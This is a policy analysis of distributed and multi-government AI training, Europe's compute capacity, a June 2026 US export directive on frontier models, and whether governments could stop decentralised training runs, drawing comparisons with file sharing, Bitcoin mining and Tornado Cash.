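A scattered run produces a weaker model than a conventional run with the same compute. Under DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites combine their changes. With more copies, each sees a smaller share of the text between exchanges, and averaging their changes preserves less of what they have learned. Epoch AI estimates that using eight copies cuts effective compute 1.5-fold, so a run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP would produce a model about as good as a conventional run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

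The experiments behind this estimate, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, suggest that the gap with conventional training shrinks as models grow. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than with conventional training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, it went from 0.7% higher to 0.1% lower. Even small differences matter, because reducing the loss further near the end of training takes a lot of compute.

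The experiments stopped at eight copies. Epoch AI's figure of six times as much compute at 10,000 nodes follows if every further eightfold increase in copies multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Nobody has shown that this holds for thousands of copies, or for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If it holds, a Folding@home-sized run with 10,000 copies would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of conventional training.

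The loss depends on the number of copies of the model, which can be far smaller than the number of chips. A national data centre with 10,000 well-connected chips can train a single copy, so a coalition with 12 such sites would train 12. By the same extrapolation, it would lose the equivalent of a 1.6-fold cut in compute. That is a large loss, but the coalition could make up for it by training for longer, and the experiments suggest the loss would be smaller for a large model.

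Pluralis-8B shows how the problem can limit growth. The last section of the model took the longest to process and slowed the whole network. Pluralis could have added machines there, but each would have held another copy of that section. Avraham and colleagues decided against it because they expected the extra copies to slow learning more than the added speed would help.

Better methods may reduce the loss. In *SPICE* (2026), each participant sent fewer numbers to more of the others, instead of more numbers to a few. When connections were slow, this gave better models and limited the decline in quality as the number of copies grew. Differences in speed between machines may also be manageable. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training tolerated machines ten times slower than others. Quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines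 took part in the averaging.

### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

Reinforcement learning avoids much of this loss because most of the machines only generate attempts at problems and do not train copies of their own. Generating attempts takes most of the chip time because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Each attempt is also independent of the others, so one slow machine need not hold up the rest. Epoch AI notes that the machines can use a version of the model two to five updates old. They can therefore keep working while the next version downloads.

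Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters. When every attempt at a problem scored the same, the system discarded the group because the scores gave no indication of what to change in the model, so the network had to generate more attempts for each update. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model, so only about a fifth of the total had to be in well-connected clusters.

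A network that skips pre-training by starting from an open-weight model depends on someone else releasing that model. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralised setting. Epoch AI thinks the success of that run is a step towards larger decentralised ones, but nobody has yet shown that the method works as well at that scale across many sites.

A coalition of governments could use its small or poorly connected clusters for reinforcement learning. The largest sites could pre-train the model together, and one of them could later update it while the smaller sites generated attempts at the training tasks.

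### A European run, worked out

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele estimate that Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents of operational capacity at the beginning of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Counting all confirmed and likely projects, they expect Europe to have about 3.2 million by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe's capacity would then have risen from less than a tenth of the American total to about a sixth.

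These counts probably leave out many chips. They total about 1.5 million for the two regions, while Epoch AI's worldwide figure is ten times higher. Chips elsewhere are unlikely to account for the difference, since the United States has far more computing power than China. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele may have counted only large data centres, in which case the ratio between the regions is more reliable than the totals. The missing chips would then mostly be in smaller sites, which are the hardest to use for a joint run.

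A rough calculation shows what the counted chips could do. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. If all 123,000 worked together for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the total would be

123,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The result rises and falls in proportion to the number of chips:

| Chips used for 100 days | H100-equivalents | Compute (FLOP) |
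|---|---|---|
| All of Europe's, early 2026 | 123,000 | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| A tenth of them | 12,300 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| All of Europe's, 2030 | 3.2 million | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| A tenth of them | 320,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
| All of the United States', 2030 | 19.4 million | 6.7 × 10²⁸ |

Using all its chips, Europe could have trained a model with about two-thirds of the compute that Epoch AI's figures imply for Grok 4. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and no comparable estimate appears to have been published for the leading models of 2026. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, ten times Europe's maximum. American developers also need a far smaller share of their country's capacity for one run. By Epoch AI's count, Anthropic's site at New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, more than twice the European total.

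The 40% assumption is generous for a first attempt. BOOM's researchers achieved 33% on a single supercomputer, and at that rate the total falls to about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Averaging 12 copies also loses some quality, so the result would be comparable to a conventional run of about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

A tenth of the chips would still be enough for a run of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the size of those that produced GPT-4's generation of models and nearly 90 times the size of Covenant-72B's. Governments could far exceed the record for open networks with that share of their countries' chips, though they could not match the leading American companies.

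Europe's position in 2030 depends on whether frontier training runs can keep growing fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4, they would exceed 6.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the middle of 2028. On the count by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, a run of that size would take every American chip expected in 2030 for 100 days. Developers could go somewhat further by training for longer or with less precise arithmetic, and the American total may be higher, since the count is a minimum. Even so, growth would probably have to slow before 2030, which would give a coalition more time to catch up, provided that Europe's planned data centres open as expected.

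### Why the full stock is never available

Many of the chips are already intended for other users. The EU's AI Factories, a network of 19 public facilities with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, exist to serve small companies, researchers and start-ups, according to Sieker. If a joint run took over those machines for three months, their users would have to wait or pay for American services. Other chips belong to companies, such as the 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud in Munich (The Next Web, 2026). A government would have to rent these at the market price or find a legal basis for taking them.

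Companies may own a larger share by 2030. If all 19 AI Factories reach full size and seven gigafactories open with the minimum of 100,000 H100-equivalents each, they will have fewer than 1.2 million in total. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect 3.2 million, so unless the gigafactories are much larger than the minimum, most will be elsewhere, presumably mainly in commercial data centres.

Users will also need more chips to run and adapt existing models. Futurium's *Federated Coordination for European AI Infrastructure*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform, says demand is likely to exceed supply between 2026 and 2028. It recommends linking supercomputers, AI Factories and national clusters so Europe can allocate them together. This would help a coalition find unused chips, but it would help everyone else find them too, and a training run needs the same chips for months.

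The number of usable chips is smaller still. Machines break down or go offline for maintenance, and some clusters are too small to hold a large model. The count in H100-equivalents lumps together chips from Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers, even though they need different software. The coalition would also have to set aside some compute for experiments and testing.

EUROPA's award of up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, equivalent to about 9% for 100 days, gives an idea of what governments will currently allocate to one project. A tenth of all Europe's chips is a more ambitious target, because EuroHPC has only some of them.

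A run of that size might not need several countries, however. Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000 chips of the H100 generation. At 40% utilisation for 100 days, it could reach about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what a tenth of Europe's chips could. Governments could avoid the difficulties of distributed training for runs up to that size by reserving JUPITER, if Germany and EuroHPC agreed to turn its other users away. For anything larger, they would need to combine sites or wait longer for the result.

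## Who could cut off a coalition from outside

The public supercomputers that a European coalition would combine run mainly on American chips. Nvidia designed the chips in JUPITER and MareNostrum 5, and AMD designed those in LUMI. Members could decide what to train on these machines, but they would still depend on American companies, and therefore on the US government, for replacements, software and more chips. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to the best American models in a single evening. Such an order would not affect a model trained and run on the coalition's own machines. A refusal to sell chips would be harder to avoid, though its effects would take much longer to appear.

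### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for finding weaknesses in software. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, in sectors such as energy, water and health. The countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

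At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

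The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every other model it tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company has an interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests are right, the order cut off allies without keeping the reported capability from anyone.

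On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI also limited its next release, the GPT-5.6 models, to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, although Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the administration appeared to "strong-arm" the company. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from partners abroad.

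Also on 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, though Anthropic was still working with it to widen access to Mythos 5, including for foreign organisations. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government later removed the restriction on OpenAI too.

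### How the allies reacted

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. On his way there, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they did not now "build out and diversify" (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The EU said the decision underlined its need for technological sovereignty (Semafor, *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could cut off their customers overnight.

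The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) says the partners could be countries or companies. Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement and that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

Carney's remedy of more capacity at home would reduce dependence on American models, whereas a trusted partner would still need American permission. Anthropic had already chosen the foreign organisations using Mythos 5 as trustworthy, yet they lost access with everyone else, and American organisations got it back first. There is also little sign that pressure from allies ended the ban. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its end in a post, he credited two weeks of work with Anthropic and did not mention other countries (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House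 lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### What American law allows

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under this law, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for any activity the department finds may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular customers in China.

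The June order was much broader. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic complied, and the government withdrew the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had considered whether the law authorises such an order.

It is also unclear whether Washington meant to restrict foreigners or to put pressure on one company. The US Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a wider concern about models with advanced hacking skills. Either way, allies had no published criteria to meet and no way to appeal.

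American policy on selling chips to allies is similarly open-ended. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have let 18 close allies buy advanced chips largely without limits, while capping sales to most other countries. France and Germany were among the 18, but Poland and several other EU members were not. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, according to *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026), a review by the think tank The Future Society of the arguments for building data centres in Europe. The department can now set access through bilateral arrangements and individual licensing decisions.

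This helps a European coalition in one way, because Poland no longer faces a cap that Germany would have escaped. The older controls that remained after the rule was withdrawn were aimed mainly at China and other countries of concern. But a coalition planning several years of purchases cannot count on remaining unrestricted. Washington could impose a licence requirement by sending Nvidia a letter, without issuing a new public rule. It could also use bilateral deals to offer each member different terms, which could tempt some to leave.

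The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American technology. It is meant to close the "cloud loophole", through which users who may not buy American chips can rent them instead. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but to become law it also needs the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature. The Future Society still described it as a bill in August 2026.

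The bill could matter to allies, although it mainly targets users who already face export restrictions. A licence requirement on remote access could affect ECFR's proposal for members to book time on one another's machines, because a Canadian laboratory using Nvidia chips in Germany would be using American technology remotely. A training run in which each country uses its own chips and exchanges only weights would be less exposed. The law's reach would depend on its final wording and on the department's rules for implementing it.

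### From hosted models to new chips

No government has yet cut off a pooled run, so the timings below are estimates.

| What the coalition needs | Who could refuse it | When it would feel the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted models, which developers run on their own computers for users elsewhere | American AI companies | The same day |
| Rented cloud capacity | American cloud companies, including at their sites abroad | Within hours or days |
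| Network links | Owners of cables and networks in several countries | At once, unless data can take another route |
| Software updates and support | Nvidia, AMD and other suppliers | Over months, or sooner if the software needs an active licence |
| Spare parts | Chip and server manufacturers | Over months or years, as equipment fails |
| New chips | Nvidia and AMD, or TSMC for chips the coalition designs itself | When it next needs to expand |

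The people working on a pooled run would probably need a hosted model, even though the training itself would not. Leicht's plan, for example, relies on foreign AI coding agents at first. An order like the one in June could remove the newest of these overnight. It could also stop software that uses a model automatically, because a company may have to block automated requests as well as people who log in directly, according to National Law Review. The programmers could switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, but they might work more slowly.

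Rented capacity is almost as exposed. A data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law, but if an American company owns it, the US government can give that company orders. Suppose a coalition uses 12 equal sites, three of them rented from American companies, and loses those three halfway through a 100-day run. The remaining nine would need about 67 days for the second half instead of 50, ignoring any loss of quality.

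Losing the coordinator would be worse. The run across the Dutch, Finnish and American supercomputers depended on a single virtual machine to coordinate it. If a coalition rented such a machine from an American cloud company, one order could interrupt training everywhere, even though every member still had its chips. Coordination takes little computing power, so a member can inexpensively run it on its own server and keep a copy in another country.

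Outsiders would find it harder to cut the network links. European sites can communicate over European networks. Partners in Japan, Canada or Australia would need undersea cables, some of which belong to American companies, but members could often send data by another route. The links would not need much capacity, as Google's training run across four American regions showed. If a link failed, the sites could keep training locally for a while.

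Installed software would normally keep running after its supplier withdrew support, but members would stop receiving security fixes and might have trouble adding newer equipment. Some commercial software checks for a valid licence over the internet and could stop working much sooner. Members would have to find and replace any such programs before the training run began.

A ban on spare parts would shrink a cluster gradually. If 5% to 10% of its chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, a cluster that started with 10,000 chips would still have about 7,300 to 8,600 after three years. Operators could slow the decline by buying extra chips in advance or taking parts from broken servers. Power supplies, cooling equipment and network switches also fail, but more manufacturers make them.

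A refusal to sell new chips would keep the coalition from growing but would not affect a training run already under way. Chips in a member's data centre keep working unless someone has built in a way to disable them or make them depend on outside permission. If frontier training runs kept growing fivefold a year while the coalition's stayed the same size, the coalition would fall behind by a further factor of 25 in two years.

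The coalition would not quickly escape this control by designing its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan would probably have to make the most advanced ones, and American export rules can cover goods made abroad with American technology. The United States used such a rule in 2020 to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

### How much protection a joint model would give

Pooling would therefore give a coalition more time, provided its members own most of the machines. They could run a fallback model and also use their chips as the reserve The Future Society describes, for essential public services and defence systems that lose access to foreign clouds. A chip embargo of several years would be harder to withstand, because members would have to split their ageing machines between training new models and serving a growing number of users.

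Even the June order is a weaker argument for a joint model than it first appears, because foreigners lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other older models. A joint model would have helped most of them only if it was better than those older models, and a coalition a year behind the frontier might not have built one that good. A joint model would be more useful if Washington withdrew the older models too, or if a government needed to be certain that a particular service would not stop.

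### Pressure in the other direction

Middle powers could threaten to withhold things that American AI companies need. The Netherlands could stop exports of ASML's lithography machines, which print chips. South Korea could stop exports of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, since SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory.

Lithography is difficult to use as a threat because a cutoff would take effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting new machines, chipmakers would keep using the ones they have. Withdrawing ASML's engineers and spare parts would hurt sooner, since the machines need regular maintenance. But chips take months to make, and American AI companies would still have all the chips in their data centres, so they would have noticed little during the 19 days in June.

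An embargo would also hurt the coalition. ASML's largest customers include TSMC and the South Korean memory manufacturers, so the resulting chip shortage would reach Europe too. ASML also makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, which gives Washington an obvious way to retaliate.

A memory embargo would probably take effect faster, because Nvidia cannot finish an AI chip without memory and keeps limited stocks. It would still not affect chips already in use. Micron, an American company, also makes this kind of memory, but could not quickly replace the two South Korean makers. South Korea would have to join the coalition and accept heavy losses for its companies, and Leicht already doubts that it would join.

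The events of June give little reason to think that the mere possibility of such embargoes deters Washington. Organisations in Japan and South Korea lost access to Mythos 5, even though both countries are important to the chip industry. No ally appears to have threatened to withhold chip equipment or memory, so the episode doesn't show whether an explicit threat would work. Such a threat would be more believable in a long dispute over chip exports, when both sides would have time to feel the damage.

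### Would hosting American compute buy influence?

Control over sites and electricity may offer quicker leverage. A government can order a data centre on its territory to stop, whereas a lithography embargo takes months to affect anyone's computing. Some advocates therefore want Europe to attract much more AI infrastructure, including data centres owned by American companies, and offer its use in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models or a share of the chips.

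The Future Society says many of the claimed benefits depend on whether hosting would bring such influence, and it leaves that question open. It estimates that the EU has about 5% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, the United States 75% and China 15%. If Europe threatened to close such a small share, an American company could move its work elsewhere. The threat would be stronger if chips and power were scarce everywhere, because the company would have nowhere to move the work.

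Some forms of influence may also require a large minimum share of global compute. The most ambitious proposals would give Europe 15% of global AI compute within a few years, which would take more than 50 gigawatts, about ten times the power Leicht allows for his joint project. The EU plans to at least triple its total data centre capacity within five to seven years, but on some projections global compute capacity will grow by much more than that by 2030, so the EU's share could fall even if it meets its target.

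Companies would choose Europe mainly if it could supply electricity sooner than other places, and The Future Society is unsure whether that would be enough without subsidies, tax breaks or weaker environmental rules. Companies might also keep their best models out of European data centres that lacked strong protection against theft, leaving Europe to host less important work that they could more easily do without. European governments would also have to agree on when to make a threat, but the country with the data centres would lose the investment if companies left.

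The US government's order in June took only hours to override Anthropic's promises to supply its models to customers around the world. An access agreement with a company would therefore offer little security unless it also bound the US government. Even then, Washington might claim a national security exception, and the Europeans would need some way to penalise it for doing so.

If an American company owned a data centre in Europe, the host government could cut off its electricity, and the US government could order the company to stop serving European customers. Europe would have the stronger position only if the company needed the site more than Europeans needed the services running there.

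## What happens when one site is shut down

Closing a data centre takes some chips out of use. Whether it also ends a training run depends on where the other chips are, who has a checkpoint and who could restart the run. Even if training ends, a finished or half-finished model can run on machines that had no part in training it.

| Type of run | Training after one site closes | Who holds checkpoints | Who can restart it | Can people still use the model? |
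|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | Stops | The owner | The owner, at another large site | Yes, wherever the owner runs a copy |
| One company, many sites | Slows down | The company | The company | Yes, until the company withdraws it |
| Several governments | Slows down | Usually every member | Any member, but slowly if alone | Yes, in any country with a copy |
| Open network | Hardly changes | Participants, and often the public | Anyone with enough chips | Yes, if the weights are public or enough of the network survives |

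Unlike a company or a group of governments, an open network may have nobody who can receive an order to stop and carry it out, but only if no coordinator remains.

### One data centre

If all the chips are at one site, closing it stops training at once. The company loses only what the model has learned since the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), usually a small part of the run. Checkpoints are easy to keep elsewhere, since even a very large model fits on a few disks. The company can therefore resume as soon as it finds another site of similar size. Sites that large are scarce, so the delay could be long, but only an order to the company itself would make the halt last.

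Users might notice nothing, because developers can run their models in other data centres. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered training, evaluation and tool use, and closing a training site would have stopped only the training.

### Many sites under one owner

The best evidence that a run can survive the loss of a site comes from Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026. Its clusters train without waiting for one another, and a central syncer merges their work. In most of the tests, the syncer needed a response from only one cluster to continue. It waited briefly for others when there was time and left out any that did not respond. A cluster that returns after a long absence copies the current model from a working one and rejoins while the rest keep training.

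Google's engineers tested the design by simulating chip failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 1.2 million chips would have a failure about every 26 seconds. When a chip failed, its whole group dropped out and came back after a random delay. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* gives the share of the chips' time that went into useful training:

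| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 72% | 27% |
| Conventional, but able to continue without failed chips | 88% | 58% |
| Decoupled, two clusters | 94% | 70% |
| Decoupled, eight clusters | 98% | 88% |
| Decoupled, 16 clusters | 99% | 93% |

More clusters help because each failure interrupts only the cluster where it happens. It is fairer to compare the 88% with the 58% than with the 27% Douillard uses in his announcement, because Google already has a conventional method that can continue without failed chips. The advantage is also much smaller at 150,000 chips, which is closer to the size of today's large sites.

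The failures did little harm to the model. The engineers trained models with five billion parameters on roughly a thousand real chips and simulated failures by reducing the text processed at each step. With eight clusters and failures simulated at the rate of a 1.2-million-chip system, the model averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for conventional training without failures.

Short, random failures are a poor test of what happens when a government closes a site for good. Two other tests come closer. Douillard reports that training continued after the loss of entire clusters, which later rejoined. In an experiment on borrowing spare chips, engineers repeatedly increased the number of clusters from four to 16 and then cut it back. The resulting two-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7% on text, compared with 60.6% for one trained on four clusters throughout. Withdrawing three-quarters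 of the clusters therefore did not visibly harm the model, though the original four were always available.

Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight clusters across four American regions about as fast as it did with all eight in one data centre. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods, but the paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning conventional training across regions would arrange faster links in advance. The run tested speed over long distances and did not include simulated failures.

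No published test covers the loss of the syncer, or the permanent loss of a site in a real run across regions. The syncer runs on ordinary processors, which the engineers expect to fail less often than AI chips, and the system saves checkpoints so Google could restart after a major failure. Google could also switch the syncer off and leave it off. A government would achieve much less by closing one building than it would in a conventional run, but ordering Google to stop the run would be just as effective.

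### A run pooled by several governments

With DiLoCo, every national cluster in a pooled run holds a full copy of the model. If the Netherlands shut down its machine, the other members could continue with their own copies, and the Dutch would probably still have theirs. In the three-supercomputer run, the Dutch machine continued alone when the other two dropped out.

If members keep their training data at their own sites, closing a site also removes its data from the rest of the run. A coalition that lost its Polish site, for example, might end up with a model weaker in Polish. Closing the site with the coordinating server would interrupt training everywhere until the members started a replacement.

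The coordinator can end joint training by refusing to combine any more updates. A government that disagrees can still continue from its own checkpoint, but with far fewer chips. If 12 equal sites are halfway through a 100-day run when the coordinator stops it, one member working alone would need 600 days to finish, and three working together would need 200. The model would probably be out of date by then. But a half-trained model might already be useful, and adapting it to a particular task takes much less compute than finishing the run.

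Whether people can keep using the model depends on what the founders agreed. If one body runs it for everyone, that body can withdraw it, as long as no member has kept a copy. If each country runs the model itself, as contributors to the *Blueprint* suggested on the OECD's website, use stops only when every government complies.

A coalition could keep tighter control by giving each site only some of the model's layers, so that no member could run the model alone. But then losing one site would stop training unless another site had a spare copy of its layers. If sites hold full copies instead, a pooled run can survive a closure, but the coalition has a harder time enforcing its own decision to stop.

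### An open network of volunteers

Shutting down one participant's machines makes little difference if others are waiting to join. Lidin and colleagues explain that the system used to train Covenant-72B kept slightly more participants active than it used, so that another could quickly replace any that left. About 17 participants contributed to each update, so losing one without a replacement would have slowed training by about 6%.

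Every participant held the full model, and Covenant AI has published checkpoints from during and after training under a licence that lets anyone use them. Anyone with suitable chips could therefore resume training from an intermediate checkpoint, though doing so alone would be slow. The main training took about 80 days at the network's average speed, so one participant with the minimum eight chips would have needed nearly four years for the same work.

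Stopping the training would not have stopped people from using the published versions. The unextractable model that Long proposes could run only inside the network, so shutting down enough of the network would end both training and use, though an authority would find this very hard to do.

Most open networks still have organisers who can interfere with a run. The off switch disappears completely only if nobody can exclude participants, change the rules they follow or switch off something they all need. Removing the central server meets only part of this condition.

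### Who can pause today's networks

Psyche, the network on which Nous Research trained Consilience, gives some of the coordinator's work to a program on the Solana blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. This program, called a smart contract, keeps the list of participants, assigns each one its data and moves the run from one stage to the next. It pauses training briefly so newcomers can download the model, and returns to waiting if too few participants remain. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the network as "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant".

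Nous nevertheless kept a good deal of control. It started Psyche as a trial network that participants needed permission to join, and the guide for people who set up runs includes a command to pause and resume them. Hugging Face could remove the checkpoints that participants upload there, although newcomers can also get the model from other participants.

Nous also planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, but the version Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on only 1.2 trillion. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* announces a move to several new models and presents this as the company's own decision.

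Covenant AI trained its model on Templar, its section of a blockchain network called Bittensor. Anyone with suitable hardware could offer to take part, but a program called a validator chose whose work to use in each round, mainly by measuring how much each contribution reduced the model's errors. Participants exchanged their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company.

The developers could also change how the network trained. They lengthened the schedule and, when progress slowed, reduced the strength of each combined update from 1 to 0.65. If they had set it to zero and the participants had accepted this, the model would have stopped changing. The developers therefore had a practical way to pause the run, although Lidin and colleagues do not describe a pause command.

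Bittensor's leaders may also have had some power over the project. In April 2026, a month after publishing its results, Covenant AI left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects and effectively controlled the three-person group that approves network upgrades. The Block, a cryptocurrency news outlet, reported the dispute in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026).

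Steeves denied the next day that he could suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Dare is right, one person could have made participation unprofitable without disabling any chips. The price of Bittensor's token fell 15% within two hours of the announcement, so a dispute among organisers can cut participants' earnings whoever is right.

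Prime Intellect chose who could contribute chips to INTELLECT-1, so it could have excluded any contributor. For INTELLECT-2, the company ran the machines that updated the weights, and switching them off would have ended the training even if outside contributors had kept their own machines running. It has published both models, so it cannot stop people from using them.

Pluralis kept even more control over Pluralis-8B. Only its own machines held the first and last sections of the model, so outsiders could not continue the training without those machines or restart it from the parts they held. The network Long proposes, which nobody can halt, is quite different from what his company has built so far.

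Gensyn, another start-up developing decentralised AI, has an archive of "paused testnet products" in its documentation, which suggests that it too can suspend at least some of its products. None of the networks described here is fully decentralised as Kryś and colleagues use the term.

One reason is that participants' work is hard to check. A network can repeat a calculation and compare the answers, but two identical chips can give slightly different answers because of rounding. Requiring a close match will reject honest work, but allowing larger differences lets an attacker gradually push the model in a chosen direction. Nous Research says a practical solution is still an open problem.

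Until open networks have better checks against sabotage, the easiest defences are to admit only known participants or rely on a validator that everyone trusts. Either gives a government someone to contact. Better checks would make open networks safer but could also remove the organisers' last technical reason for staying in charge.

### File sharing after Napster

Governments and courts have dealt with other networks that had no single site. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but its own servers held the index of who had each song. American record companies sued, a court ordered Napster to block copyrighted songs, and the service closed in July 2001.

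Users moved to successors such as Gnutella, which spread the index across their own computers. Copyright owners then sued the companies that supplied the software. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that Grokster could be liable for encouraging people to break the law, and in 2010 a court ordered LimeWire to stop distributing and supporting its program, but Gnutella kept running.

These cases probably helped to reduce file sharing, but did not end it. The market research firm NPD estimated that 16% of American internet users downloaded music from file-sharing networks in late 2007 and 9% in late 2010. Cheap legal services may account for much of the decline.

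A song download needs the network for only a few minutes, whereas a training run needs many expensive chips working together for months. File sharing is therefore a poor guide to whether a training run would survive, but a good one to what happens after a developer publishes a model. At 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B is about 144 gigabytes, a large download but well within what people already share. Legal action could make such a model harder to find, but probably could not remove every copy.

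### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin relies on computers called miners, which compete to do calculations in return for new coins. In spring 2021 a little under half of the world's mining was in China, according to researchers at the University of Cambridge. Chinese authorities began closing mines that May and extended the ban in September.

By early July, the network's total computing speed had fallen by about half. Payments slowed but never stopped, and they soon returned to their normal pace because Bitcoin automatically makes its calculations easier when miners leave. Many miners moved their machines to the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries, and the network regained its former computing speed by about the end of the year.

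China largely achieved its domestic aim at first, but the Cambridge researchers later estimated that it again had about a fifth of the world's mining in January 2022. The ban shows that a network can survive the loss of one country's share, even if that share is nearly half.

A training network would recover less easily from losing a site. When participants leave, it could reduce the work only by training a smaller or worse model. If it lost half its chips, training would take twice as long, and the model might be obsolete by the time it was finished. Moving the chips could also be harder, because advanced AI chips are subject to export controls.

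The owners would also have less reason to move their chips. A Bitcoin mining machine can do almost nothing else, so its owner had to move it or lose most of its value. AI chips are useful to many other customers. Nous Research presents contributors' ability to leave at fairly short notice for better-paid work as an advantage of Psyche. If a large country made participation illegal, many owners there would probably rent their chips to someone else.

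### The action against Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix different people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace payments. In 2020 its founders gave up the power to change the main contracts, so they could not switch them off after that. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, saying North Korean hackers had used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars.

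After the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, its contracts kept working, but the main website went offline and several companies blocked access. Over the next month, the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by about two-thirds, according to the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis. A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that contracts nobody could control were not property the Treasury could sanction, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

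Prosecutors had more success against the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges. Such cases may discourage other developers, but they came too late to give anyone control over the contracts.

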